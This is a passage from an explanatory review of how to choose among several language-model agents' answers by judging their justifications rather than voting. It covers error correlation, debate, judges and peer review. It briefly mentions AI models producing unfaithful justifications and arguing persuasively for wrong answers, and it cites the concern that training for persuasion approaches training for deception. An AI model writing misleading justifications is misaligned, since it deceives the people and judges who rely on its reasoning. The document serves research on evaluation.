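# Selecting among several AI agents' answers by their justifications, and whether the stated reasons track correctness

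## The proposal and the distinctions it depends on

Selection by justification is a method for choosing one answer from those given by several AI agents. The agents are usually large language models, and they may be different models or repeated runs of the same one. Each agent receives the same question and returns an answer with a justification, the text it gives in support of that answer. Another agent, the selector, reads all the answers and justifications and reports the answer it finds best justified. In the pure form of the method, the selector ignores how many agents gave each answer.

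A justification may come before the answer, as a trace of the reasoning that leads to it, or after the answer, as a defence of it. A candidate is an answer together with its justification. Researchers use "judge" for any model that rates or accepts an answer, or decides a debate. A selector is a judge that chooses among several candidates.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) formalize the setting in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*. A question q goes to N agents, and agent i returns an output oᵢ containing a reasoning trace and a final answer. Voting and selection are different choices of the aggregator f, which maps the question and the outputs to a single prediction, ŷ = f(o₁, …, o_N, q).

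Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, ask for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 football World Cup and give this chain of reasoning: Qatar hosted the tournament; the capital of Qatar is Dubai; therefore the answer is Dubai. The conclusion follows from the premises, but the capital of Qatar is Doha, and Dubai is in the United Arab Emirates. Two other agents could both answer Doha for different reasons. One might reason that Qatar hosted the tournament and Doha is its capital. The other might reason that Doha is Qatar's largest city and that a country's largest city is always its capital, which is false for Turkey and Australia.

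### Counting answers and weighing confidence

A majority vote reports the most frequent answer. Here Doha wins by two to one, and the agent with the false rule about large cities counts as much as the agent that recalls the capital. Voting is the most common choice in practice. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which language models argue with one another, counted decision mechanisms and found that majority vote made up 46.4 per cent, discussion until unanimity 20.6 per cent, scoring 10.3 per cent and weighted votes 5.2 per cent.

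Majority voting is popular because a group can err less often than its best member. Ontañón and Plaza (2003), in *Justification-based Multiagent Learning*, restate the classic result that this happens if classifiers make uncorrelated errors and each errs less than half the time. Suppose five agents each answer 60 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and err independently. A majority of the five is then right about 68 per cent of the time. If all five get the same questions wrong, however, the vote is right 60 per cent of the time, no better than a single agent.

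Confidence weighting refines the count. Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023), in *RECONCILE*, had three different models discuss a question over several rounds, each giving an answer, an explanation and a confidence between 0 and 1. The team's answer is the one with the largest total confidence behind it:

â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ f(pᵢ) · 1(aᵢ = a)

In this formula, pᵢ is the confidence that agent i states, f (here a different function from the aggregator above) recalibrates it, and the last term is 1 if agent i gave answer a and 0 otherwise. If the Dubai agent states a confidence of 0.9 and the two Doha agents state 0.5 and 0.3, then without recalibration Dubai wins by 0.9 to 0.8. Because no term in the sum depends on whether an agent's premises are true, the false premise does not count against Dubai, and the weights overturn a correct majority.

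The measured benefit of the weights was small. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, Chen and colleagues' full system scored 79.0 per cent. It scored 77.7 per cent without confidence estimates in the discussion and with a plain majority vote at the end. They tested on samples of 100 questions and report standard deviations of 1.6 and 1.3 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The explanations play a part in this system, since the agents read them before revising their answers, but the final formula uses only the answers and confidences.

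### The motive, and what has to be true for it

Reading the agents' justifications could help when their votes are not independent. Yang and colleagues argue that language models are poor independent voters because they often share training data, biases from later tuning, and cues in the prompt. Several agents can then converge on the same unsupported rationale, which Yang and colleagues call "confabulation consensus". If two agents in the World Cup example had confused Dubai with Doha, the vote would have returned Dubai, but a selector could still have returned Doha because the remaining agent had a good argument for it.

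Systems do lose correct answers in this way. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, tested four ways of answering 2,450 medical questions. A single response was right 39.88 per cent of the time, and a vote over five responses was right 41.06 per cent of the time but used about five times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). They also computed the ceiling, the share of questions on which at least one of the initial responses was correct. This was 13 to 14 percentage points above the accuracy of the final answers from the systems that generated several responses. A selector could not close all of that gap, because lucky guesses also raise the ceiling, and a guess with no good reason behind it gives the selector little to recognise.

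*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), a study on a visual-puzzle benchmark, reports a case where the lone agent did win. Judges that read the complete reasoning traces solved a net seven more puzzles than a majority vote, and in all seven the correct answer had been a minority answer. In one of them, only a single solver had found it. The judge observed that the candidates agreed on the main pattern and differed only over what happens at the edges, which the worked examples left open. It then submitted one answer for each reading, using both of the guesses the benchmark allows. The judge used the traces intelligently, but submitting both answers is easier than choosing only the lone solver's.

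The method assumes that better justifications tend to accompany correct answers and that the selector can tell which justifications are better. Either assumption can fail without the other. The first fails when agents argue equally well for right and wrong answers, which leaves even a perfect judge of arguments with no signal. The second fails when the selector cannot follow a good argument. *Reasoning Court* (2025), which has a judge compare two agents' reasoning on questions that take several steps of research, reports a failure of the second kind, in which the judge sometimes sided with the less informed answer even though the critical evidence was present.

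### Where the idea came from

It is hard to name one inventor. A close early relative dates from 2003, long before language models could write a usable justification. Ontañón and Plaza built committees of agents that classified marine sponges, each from its own private store of past cases. An agent returned a class and a symbolic justification, a short description (no gemmules, say, and a skeleton of a certain form) that fitted both the new sponge and the stored cases supporting the classification. Every agent then checked the description against its own store. Writing Y for the number of fitting cases that belong to the proposed class and N for the number that do not, the agent that had posed the problem computed the confidence in a justification J over all the stores:

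C(J) = ΣY / (ΣY + ΣN)

In their worked example, two justifications for the class Hadromerida score 0.85 and 0.91, and one for Axinellida scores 0.40. The agent adds the scores for each class and reports the class with the larger sum, here Hadromerida with 1.76 against 0.40. The committee therefore examines the reasons, partly against data that their author has never seen. But because it still votes by adding scores, a single justification with a perfect score of 1 would lose to two for another class that score 0.51 each.

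AI safety researchers came to the idea of judging between arguments by a different route. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) wanted a way to train systems on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two agents, each trying to win, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical question for any particular setting. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits them with introducing this kind of debate.

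In a debate, an agent that hears its opponent say Dubai is the capital of Qatar has an incentive to object, whereas a selector that only reads finished justifications must find the error without help. Debate also has a different purpose. Its verdict is a training signal, and after training the system can stop once the agents have stated their answers. Irving and colleagues raised two worries about debate that also apply to selection: people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and training agents to be as convincing as possible sounds close to training them to deceive.

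The following year Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, gave each possible answer to a reading-comprehension question its own agent. Each agent quoted the sentences of the passage that would most persuade a judge model of its assigned answer, right or wrong. They then showed single quoted sentences to people who had not seen the passage. On RACE, a set of school examination questions with four options, readers shown the most effective agent's sentences chose its answer 74.6 per cent of the time when it was right and 31.1 per cent when it was wrong. Much of that gap existed without the evidence, since readers who saw no sentence chose the same answers 52.5 and 15.8 per cent of the time. The evidence raised the selection of right answers by 22 percentage points and of wrong answers by 15, nearly doubling how often readers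 chose the wrong ones.

In 2023, several groups extended this work to language models that write out their reasoning. In *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (2023), another model reads several chains of reasoning and returns an answer, replacing a vote over the chains' conclusions. That model may combine facts from different chains, so it does more than select. *Automatic Model Selection with Large Language Models for Reasoning* (2023) is closer to pure selection because a language model reads two worked solutions to a problem and picks one, although the solutions come from different solving methods rather than from a group of agents.

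The best-known multi-agent work of that period still chose answers by vote. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024; first circulated in 2023), copies of a model read one another's responses and revise their own over several rounds. There is no selector, so if the copies still disagree at the end, the majority answer stands. *RECONCILE* followed, using different models and weighting votes by confidence, as described above. By 2026, Yang and colleagues had stated the proposal plainly. Their auditor picks the line of reasoning that the evidence supports best and does not treat the number of agents behind it as direct evidence that it is correct.

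### Four properties that are easy to confuse

"Best justified" can mean several things. Whether an answer is correct does not depend on the justification given for it. A justification is plausible if it seems convincing, sound if its premises are true and its steps support the answer, and faithful if it reports what actually led the model to the answer. The three World Cup agents differ on these properties.

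| Agent's answer and reason | Correct answer | Plausible | Sound | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai, because it is Qatar's capital | No | Yes, to a reader who does not know the capital | No, a premise is false | The text cannot settle it |
| Doha, because it is Qatar's capital | Yes | Yes | Yes | The text cannot settle it |
| Doha, because the largest city is always the capital | Yes | Yes, to a reader who lets the rule pass | No, the rule is false | The text cannot settle it |

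The justifications that name a capital differ by one word. Their logic is the same, so a selector that looks only at whether each step follows from the last has no ground for preferring Doha. Zhang and colleagues call the underlying error conflation, and define it for a single step s of an argument. Let R(s) be the judge's score, and let g(s, d) run from −1, when a retrieved document d contradicts the step, through 0 to +1, when the document supports it. The score conflates logic with fact if

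R(s) ≥ δ while max over d of g(s, d) ≤ η

for some positive δ and negative η. In words, the step earns a high mark although even the most favourable document contradicts it. They class the Dubai step as a severe case, with δ = 0.85 and η = −0.8, and argue that a judge without access to documents is open to this error by construction, since nothing it reads distinguishes a supported step from a fluent unsupported one. That is right about what the judge reads, though a judge may also remember where the capital of Qatar is.

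A sound deductive argument guarantees a correct answer, but an unsound argument can also lead to one, as with the agent that used the rule about large cities. Measuring a selector by accuracy alone rewards it for picking that agent, even though the same rule would give Istanbul as the capital of Turkey.

Faithfulness, meaning whether the stated steps are the ones that produced the answer, is a separate matter. An agent that correctly names Doha as the capital may have worked through the steps it lists, or it may have produced "Doha" by association with "Qatar" and "World Cup" and written the steps afterwards. Both processes can yield the same text. Models can write justifications for an answer they are assigned. For example, one prompt in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) gives a model an explanation for one option and asks it to rewrite the text to support another,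 in the same style and structure. An unfaithful explanation need not prevent the selector from choosing well, because a sound argument for Doha establishes the answer however the agent reached it. Unfaithfulness becomes a serious problem when the selector has to take the agent's word for something, such as a claim to have checked a figure twice.

A selector that already knows the capital can pick either Doha agent from memory, without weighing their reasons. *Reasoning Court* describes a case in which neither agent gave the correct answer, John Candy, and the judge produced it from their partial reasoning and its own stored knowledge. To account for what the model can do alone, *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) includes a control in which the same model receives the problem with no candidates. Comparisons with voting also need care because, as Ji and colleagues point out,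 most studies of multi-agent systems change how answers are generated, how agents communicate and how the final answer is chosen all at once. The questions are whether the selector chooses correct answers more often than a vote over the same candidates and, where it does, whether the justifications explain the improvement.

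## Collecting independent answers with their justifications

A selector can only choose from the answers it is given, so its result depends heavily on how the designer collects them. The designer decides how many agents to ask, whether to use one model or several, and whether the agents draft alone. The designer also decides whether agents write the justification before or after the answer, and whether they choose their answers freely or defend assigned ones. Several of these choices affect how independent the agents' errors are. Errors are independent if one agent's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

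### Independence and the ceiling

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the Condorcet jury theorem for an odd number of independent, equally reliable voters choosing between two options. If each voter is right more than half the time, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

For the five agents in the earlier example, each right on 60 per cent of two-option questions and erring independently, the vote's 68 per cent is the sum of the chances that exactly three, four or five of them are right:

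10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683

If five agents are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all five are wrong with probability 0.4⁵, or about 0.010. At least one is therefore right on 99.0 per cent of questions, which is the highest accuracy possible for any rule that only picks among their answers. A majority vote is right on 68.3 per cent. On another 30.7 per cent, one or two agents have the right answer but are outvoted, and a selector can improve on the vote only on these questions. If the agents' errors coincide completely, the highest possible accuracy falls to 60 per cent, the same as the vote's, and no selector can help because every candidate is wrong whenever the vote is wrong.

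Real groups lie between full independence and complete agreement. Suppose five agents share a single answer on 39 per cent of the questions and answer independently on the rest. Any two then have an error correlation of 0.39, close to a value that one study found for real models.

| Agents' errors | Vote is right | At least one agent is right | Right answer present but outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
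| Independent | 68.3% | 99.0% | 30.7% |
| Correlation of 0.39 | 65.0% | 83.8% | 18.7% |
| Identical | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0% |

From the first row to the second, the vote's accuracy falls by about 3 points and the ceiling by about 15. Shared errors therefore reduce a selector's potential accuracy more than a vote's actual accuracy. A high ceiling does not guarantee that the candidates are useful. Five agents that answer two-option questions by flipping coins have a ceiling of 96.9 per cent, but their justifications would not help a selector identify the correct answer.

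### How far real models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another leaderboard, Helm. On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if models picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

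The chance figures assume that a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the wrong options. On many questions, one wrong option accounts for most of the errors, so some of the agreement may come from the questions rather than from similarities between the models. In either case, the selector reads several justifications for the same mistake.

On a two-option question, two wrong agents always agree, and what matters is how often they are wrong together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The main test used 1,000 items on which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ̄, was 0.391. Kohli converted it into an effective number of independent voters with a formula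 from survey statistics, where k is the number of models:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

For nine models this gives the equivalent of 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/φ̄, or about 2.6. The panel's vote was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. All nine models were wrong on 5.1 per cent, so selecting among their answers could be right on at most 94.9 per cent. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, since the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But on the 179 items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

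In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions and found a similar gap. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

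Manrique and colleagues attribute the vote's result to these shared errors, but the make-up of the panel also matters. The models' accuracies ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 per cent, with a mean of about 75. The vote did much better than a typical member but worse than the best one, partly because it counted the weakest models' answers equally. They also conclude that no unsupervised rule, meaning one that works without known answers, can recover the correct answers present in the panel's responses. That goes beyond their evidence, since they tested only a vote. Their prompt had each model justify its choice and explain why it rejected every other option, so a selector could have used those justifications.

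### One model or several, and how many agents

Using one model is simple, and repeated runs can differ because a model usually samples its words at random. The benefit of repeating depends on availability, the share of the model's sampled answers to a question that are correct. If availability is 60 per cent on every question, five runs behave like the independent agents in the example. But if the model always gets 60 per cent of the questions right and never the other 40 per cent, five runs are no more accurate than one, and only another model or new information can raise accuracy above 60 per cent.

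Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, compared teams of 2 to 16 agents on seven benchmarks. They built the teams from three small open models and varied both the model and the persona, a line in the prompt such as "You are an expert mathematician". Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four members, and mixed teams at about eight. With voting, two agents that differed in both model and persona scored 67.7 per cent, while sixteen identical agents scored 65.3 per cent. The highest score across team sizes was 65.5 per cent for identical agents, 66.0 per cent when only the personas differed, 71.5 per cent when only the models differed, and 76.9 per cent when both differed.

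Yang, Qu and colleagues compared mixed teams with the average of the three single-model teams, so a mixed team could come out ahead partly because it contained the strongest model. Kohli and Manrique and colleagues compared their panels with the best member and found little or no gain from voting. These results are compatible, since mixing models protects a designer who does not know which model is best from choosing a weak one, but it may not beat the best model.

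In Kohli's panel of nine models, removing any one of six models improved the vote, but removing a model can never raise the ceiling on a selector's accuracy. A weak model that is occasionally the only one to answer correctly is therefore more useful to a good selector than to a vote. It also adds wrong answers with fluent arguments, which a poor selector may choose.

Mixing models from different families does not ensure that they make different errors. Kohli found that errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each family lowered the effective number of voters to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items.

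*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) proposes auditing a group of models for shared failures by comparing how they write. Tieman and Markou gave 100 open-ended prompts to 38 models and collected 50 responses per prompt from each model. They then used a compression program to measure how much two models' texts had in common, since texts with shared patterns take up less space when compressed together. They adjusted the result using shuffled copies of the same texts to remove the effect of character frequencies.

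Tieman and Markou found that, across ten benchmarks, pairs of models that wrote more differently gave the same wrong answer less often. After they corrected for wrong options that attract many models and held accuracy and similarity of meaning constant, the rank correlation between difference in writing and shared error averaged −0.22 and was negative on every benchmark. On a scale where zero is chance, shared error fell from 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 among those that wrote least alike. The association is modest, and they did not test whether teams of models that write differently answer better. A designer who has questions with known answers can also measure the models' shared errors directly.

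### Drafting alone or after reading others

Agents that see an earlier answer tend to follow it. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) ran discussions mostly among three copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and gave each copy a different expert persona. By default, the first agent proposed a solution and the next could improve it or propose another, but the agents often only polished the first proposal.

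Kaesberg and colleagues then had every agent draft its own solution before any discussion. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions that *RECONCILE* also used, accuracy rose by a reported 3.3 per cent, averaged over seven ways of reaching a decision. The size of the gain is unclear, because the mean accuracies they list, 58.3 and 62.8 per cent, differ by 4.5 points. In a stricter version, the agents also could not converse after the first drafts and saw only the solutions from the previous round. Accuracy rose by 7.4 per cent, and the answers were more varied than in the first version. Both results come from one dataset with three runs per condition.

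In the same study, Kaesberg and colleagues compared four kinds of voting with three kinds of consensus, in which the agents talked until more than half, more than two-thirds or all of them agreed. The agents voted on written solutions after three rounds of discussion, which is closer to selection than counting their first answers would be. Voting scored 13.2 points higher on average on the three reasoning datasets, and consensus scored 2.8 points higher on the three knowledge datasets.

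Voting's lead over consensus on reasoning tasks varied widely. It was 26.4 points on MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries, and 13.1 on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD 2.0, but only 0.2 on StrategyQA. Consensus led on knowledge questions by 1.3 to 4.9 points, though repeated runs often varied by 2 or 3 points. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that voting keeps several lines of reasoning open, while consensus makes agents check one another's facts. They also noticed that a solution that looks right but contains some false statements can easily win a vote. A selector that judges answers by how plausible they seem could choose such a solution too.

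Working alone is a disadvantage when a task involves a lot of searching. In *AgentFugue* (2026), copies of one model shared their partial work while searching the web for hard-to-find facts. Individual agents became more accurate as the team grew to about five, and each needed fewer searches because it could build on what the others had found. The agents still followed varied paths, so sharing evidence does not necessarily make them all reason alike.

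Agents that read each other's work can also reach an answer that none of them had at first. Du and colleagues asked three copies of a model for the value of 8 + 14 × 15 + 20 − 3 × 26, and the copies answered 236, −214 and 210. After reading one another's work, all three gave the correct answer, 160. A selector limited to the first drafts could not have chosen it. But revision can also remove a correct minority answer. A designer can guard against this by storing the first drafts, so that the selector has both versions.

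### Justification before or after the answer

A language model writes its text in order, so its reasoning can change the answer only if it writes the reasoning first. This is the main argument for asking for reasoning before the answer, and single agents seem to benefit. When Kaesberg and colleagues asked one copy of Llama 3 8B to reason step by step, its average score rose on all six datasets, for instance from 44.8 to 53.1 per cent on the general-knowledge test MMLU, though some of the gains were within the variation between runs.

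Reasoning before answering can also make models' errors more alike. Kohli's models normally replied with a single word. When Kohli had them reason first, the average error correlation rose from 0.391 to 0.456, the effective number of voters fell from 2.18 to 1.94, and the vote's accuracy fell from 72.0 to 69.2 per cent. Kohli attributes this to models that reason in similar ways reinforcing the same mistakes. The experiment did not directly test justifications written after the answer. Those should leave the correlation roughly unchanged, because each model's answer is already fixed.

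A justification written after the answer is easier to keep short and uniform, which helps a selector compare many candidates. Manrique and colleagues, for example, used a template that puts the chosen option first, then the justification, then a reason for rejecting each of the other options. But a model that has made a mistake will go on to defend it, and a polished defence may make a judge too ready to accept the wrong answer.

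The order of the answer and justification in a reply does not always show which the model worked out first. Manrique and colleagues also prompted the models to analyse all four options before choosing, and some models reason at length in a separate trace before writing the visible reply. Even a trace written before the answer may not show what led to it.

### Free and assigned answers

When an agent is free to choose its answer, the choice itself is evidence. If the agent is right on 60 per cent of two-option questions, the odds that its answer is correct are 3 to 2 before anyone reads the justification. Suppose the selector then reads a justification of a quality that is twice as common with right answers as with wrong ones. The odds become 3/2 × 2, or 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75 per cent.

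If the designer instead picks one of the two options at random and tells the agent to defend it, the agent may believe the opposite of what it writes, so the selector has only the argument to go on. The odds that the defended option is correct start at 1 to 1, and an argument with the same two-to-one weight raises them to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The number of agents on each side isn't evidence for either option, because the designer chose it.

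Assigning an agent to argue for each option does ensure that the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is always among the candidates, so a perfect selector would score 100 per cent however little the agents know. This is useful when models make the same mistakes. On the 51 items that Kohli's whole panel missed, about half of the errors were wrong answers of "contradiction". No selector could have found the right label among the panel's answers to those items, but an agent told to argue for that label would have put it forward.

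Assigning answers to agents also gives every wrong option a defender. In work by Perez and colleagues, agents that each argued for an assigned answer made readers more likely to choose wrong answers as well as right ones. When agents choose their own answers, options that none of them finds credible go undefended, so the selector has fewer bad arguments to recognize. Assignment is also harder with open questions, which have no list of options, so the designer has to collect free answers first. If the agents then defend only those answers, the selector's maximum possible accuracy does not rise.

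## Comparing the justifications

The selector can grade each candidate on its own, compare two at a time, or evaluate the whole list in one prompt. The answering agents can also grade one another's work, in which case the system needs no separate selector. Another approach compares only the points where the arguments differ.

The table shows how many language model calls each approach needs once N candidates exist, and which error the approach is most prone to.

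| Way of reading | Calls for N candidates | Calls for five | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark each candidate alone | N | 5 | High marks for a plausible wrong argument that nothing contradicts |
| Compare every pair | N(N − 1)/2 | 10 | The order of the two sways the choice; A can beat B, B beat C and C beat A |
| Read the whole list | 1 | 1 | The selector follows the largest group or misses a detail in a long prompt |
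| Agents mark one another | N(N − 1) | 20 | Reviewers share the mistake they are marking |
| Compare branches where arguments part | At most N − 1 | Up to 4 | One wrong choice early on discards the correct line |

Counting calls ignores the length of each prompt. In Johan Land's puzzle-solving system, described in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, a judge reads up to 29 candidates in one prompt of 30,000 to 80,000 tokens. Comparing every pair of 29 candidates would take 406 shorter calls. A knock-out tournament would take only 28, but it would eliminate a correct candidate after one loss. Land did not test pairwise comparison or a tournament.

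### Marking candidates one at a time

When a selector is given only the argument for Dubai, nothing contradicts it, but adding the argument for Doha at least shows that the agents disagree about the capital. Land tried and abandoned a judge that scored each candidate on whether its reasoning was logically consistent. In these puzzles, a few solved examples illustrate a hidden rule, and a candidate can reason without error from a wrong rule that happens to fit those examples.

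Peer review partly avoids this by collecting several marks for each candidate. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other*, Zhan, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had five open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters answer medical questions and mark one another's reasoning from 0 to 5, then selected the candidate with the highest combined mark. With all five models, this method averaged 81.4 per cent over three test sets, compared with 75.4 per cent for a vote among the same five and 77.7 per cent for the best single model, GPT-oss-20B. The headline figure of 82.0 per cent comes from the best of 26 combinations of models, which Zhan and colleagues picked by its test scores.

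Weak panel members did less harm with peer review than in a vote. The weakest model was right 43.7 per cent of the time on average. Adding it to a panel of the three best models lowered the vote's accuracy from 78.8 to 76.1 per cent, while accuracy with peer review rose from 81.6 to 82.0 per cent.

However, the marks reflect the answer as well as the reasoning. The rubric reserves marks of 3 and above for correct answers, so a reviewer must judge whether an answer is right before it can mark the argument. A reviewer that works out its own answer and gives high marks to those that match is in effect voting. All 15 peer-reviewed combinations for which Zhan and colleagues list results include GPT-oss-20B, the strongest model, so the gain may depend on having it among the reviewers.

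The scoring also gives harsh markers an advantage, because no agent marks its own candidate and a harsh marker's low marks therefore hurt only the other candidates. Subtracting each reviewer's average mark would remove much of this advantage. In about 15 per cent of cases the marks tied, and the system took whichever tied candidate came first. This does no harm when the tied candidates give the same answer, but otherwise the order in which the models ran determines the choice.

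### Comparing two candidates

*Reasoning Court* is the simplest case, with two agents and one judge. Each agent searches Wikipedia or a set of paragraphs in several steps, and the judge reads both agents' searches, findings and reasoning. When exactly one agent was right, the judge chose correctly in 80 of 95 cases on FEVER, a set of claims to check, and in 48 of 53 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages. Guessing between the two would have been right half the time. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, the judge corrected them in 1 of 88 cases on FEVER and in none of 115 on HotpotQA.

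One of the failures concerns the claim that the animated film *The Road to El Dorado* stars Jim Cummings. The first agent made an extra lookup, found that Cummings voices Hernán Cortés, and answered that the evidence supports the claim. The second agent missed this and answered that there was not enough information. The judge sided with the second agent, although the first agent's record contained the missing fact. Wu and Cardie, who built the system, suggest that the judge gave too little weight to the extra lookup and that "stars" is ambiguous for a supporting voice role.

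In another case, the judge was right to prefer "not enough information". The claim was that the video game *Civilization IV* had been hailed as a masterwork of filmmaking, and one agent had treated the absence of evidence as a refutation. A judge that generally favored cautious answers would have made the same choice in both cases, correctly here and wrongly in the earlier one. Checking whether one agent has found a fact that the other lacks would distinguish the two cases.

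Most of the full system's apparent advantage over voting on FEVER comes from its improved prompt. The system scored 74.0 per cent and a vote among three agents 65.8, but a single agent using the improved prompt scored 70.0 without a judge. With the older prompt, a single agent scored 64.8, and adding the judge raised this only to 65.6.

On HotpotQA the single agent scored the same in both set-ups, so the lead of 42.2 over 38.6 per cent is better evidence for the judge. But not all of that lead comes from choosing between the agents' answers, because the judge may write its own answer, and in 10 cases it was right when neither agent was. If those cases come from one run of the 500 test questions, they account for 2 of the 3.6 percentage points.

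### Reading the whole list

With more than two candidates, comparing them all in one prompt takes the fewest calls. Land used three judges in parallel. Each judge named a first choice, worth two points, and a second choice, worth one. The two answers with the most points became the system's two permitted guesses. Judging cost $1.85 per puzzle, or 13 per cent of the total.

At least one candidate was correct on 144 of the 167 public test puzzles, and the judges picked a correct one on 127 of these. Their net lead over the vote was seven puzzles, so taking the two most frequent answers would have solved 120. Of the puzzles with a correct candidate, the vote therefore missed 24 and the judges missed 17. These figures come from a single run, on puzzles that Land had also used to tune the system.

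The failures show how a list judge can revert to choosing the most common answer. In one puzzle, the examples show water flowing downward, and the test adds walls that block the flow. Most of the 29 candidates ignored the walls, and a few handled them correctly. The judge noted that most had converged on the same rule and discarded the others as outliers. It had no instruction to favour the majority, but it could see which answer was most common because candidates with identical answers stay in the list as separate entries.

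Longer lists of answers can also make the choice harder. When Wu and Cardie increased the number of agents from two to five in *Reasoning Court*, accuracy fell from 42.2 to 36.6 per cent on HotpotQA and from 74.0 to 70.6 on FEVER, but rose from 36.0 to 38.4 on MuSiQue, a harder set of multi-step questions. They made the agents' sampling more random at the same time, so worse candidate answers may explain part of the decline.

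Giving the selector the explanations doesn't always help either. *Multi-LLM Verification for Question Answering under Conflicting Contexts* (Rakshit and Flanigan, 2025) uses 813 questions with snippets from Google Search, which conflict for about a quarter of the questions. GPT-4o, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each gave an answer and an explanation. Each model then took a turn as the verifier, picking the best of the three answers with or without seeing the explanations.

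| Verifier | With explanations | Answers only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.09% | 58.06% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.69% | 58.92% |
| Claude 4 | 59.29% | 58.79% |

With the explanations, GPT-4o got about 16 fewer questions right, DeepSeek-R1 about 10 fewer, and Claude 4 about 4 more. These differences are small, and Rakshit and Flanigan report no test of whether they exceed chance, but there is no sign of a general benefit. The verifier had the snippets either way, so an explanation that only repeated them added little.

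One of their questions suggests how an explanation can mislead. When the three models were asked where the surname Tavarez comes from, the first answered Spain, the second Portugal and Spain, and the third the Dominican Republic. The third model's explanation cites four snippets and a count of 27,409 people with the name. The evidence is accurate, but it shows where the name is common today, not where it comes from.

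Rakshit and Flanigan also report that every verifier except GPT-4o with explanations beat a majority vote, which scored 56.33 per cent. The vote is a doubtful baseline, however, because its scores match those of DeepSeek-R1 alone to two decimal places on all six measures, which would be an odd coincidence.

A designer can give the selector a more structured procedure for reading the justifications. *AgentCDM*, by Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, borrows a method from intelligence analysis in which the analyst lists the competing hypotheses, pools the evidence, and marks each item as consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis. The selector then prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Averaged over three multiple-choice sets and five models, a selector without this guidance scored 66.0 per cent, no better than the best of several voting rules. With the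 guidance, the same models averaged 67.9 per cent, though GPT-4 fell from 71.2 to 64.2 per cent on MMLU-Pro, the hardest set.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a small model to decide in this way, and the average rose to 77.5 per cent. It is doubtful how much of the gain came from better selection. On MMLU-Pro, the trained selector scored 61.8 per cent with candidates from Mistral-7B, which were right only 32.5 per cent of the time. It scored much the same with candidates from models that were right about one and a half times as often. The system lets the selector construct a new answer, and the similar scores with weaker and stronger candidates suggest that it often did.

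### Comparing only where the arguments part

A list judge rereads everything the candidates agree on. Yang and colleagues' AgentAuditor merges the shared parts and gives only the disagreements to its selector, called the auditor. Suppose three agents are asked how many pages a printer produces if it prints 12 pages a minute for 5 minutes, pauses for 2, and then prints at the same rate for another 3.

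| Agent | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The rate is 12 pages a minute | Printing takes 5 + 3 = 8 minutes | 8 × 12 = 96 |
| B | It prints 12 pages each minute | The job lasts 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 minutes | 10 × 12 = 120 |
| C | 12 pages per minute | Total time is 10 minutes | 10 × 12 = 120 |

A vote returns 120 by two to one. The correct answer is 96, because the printer produces nothing during the pause.

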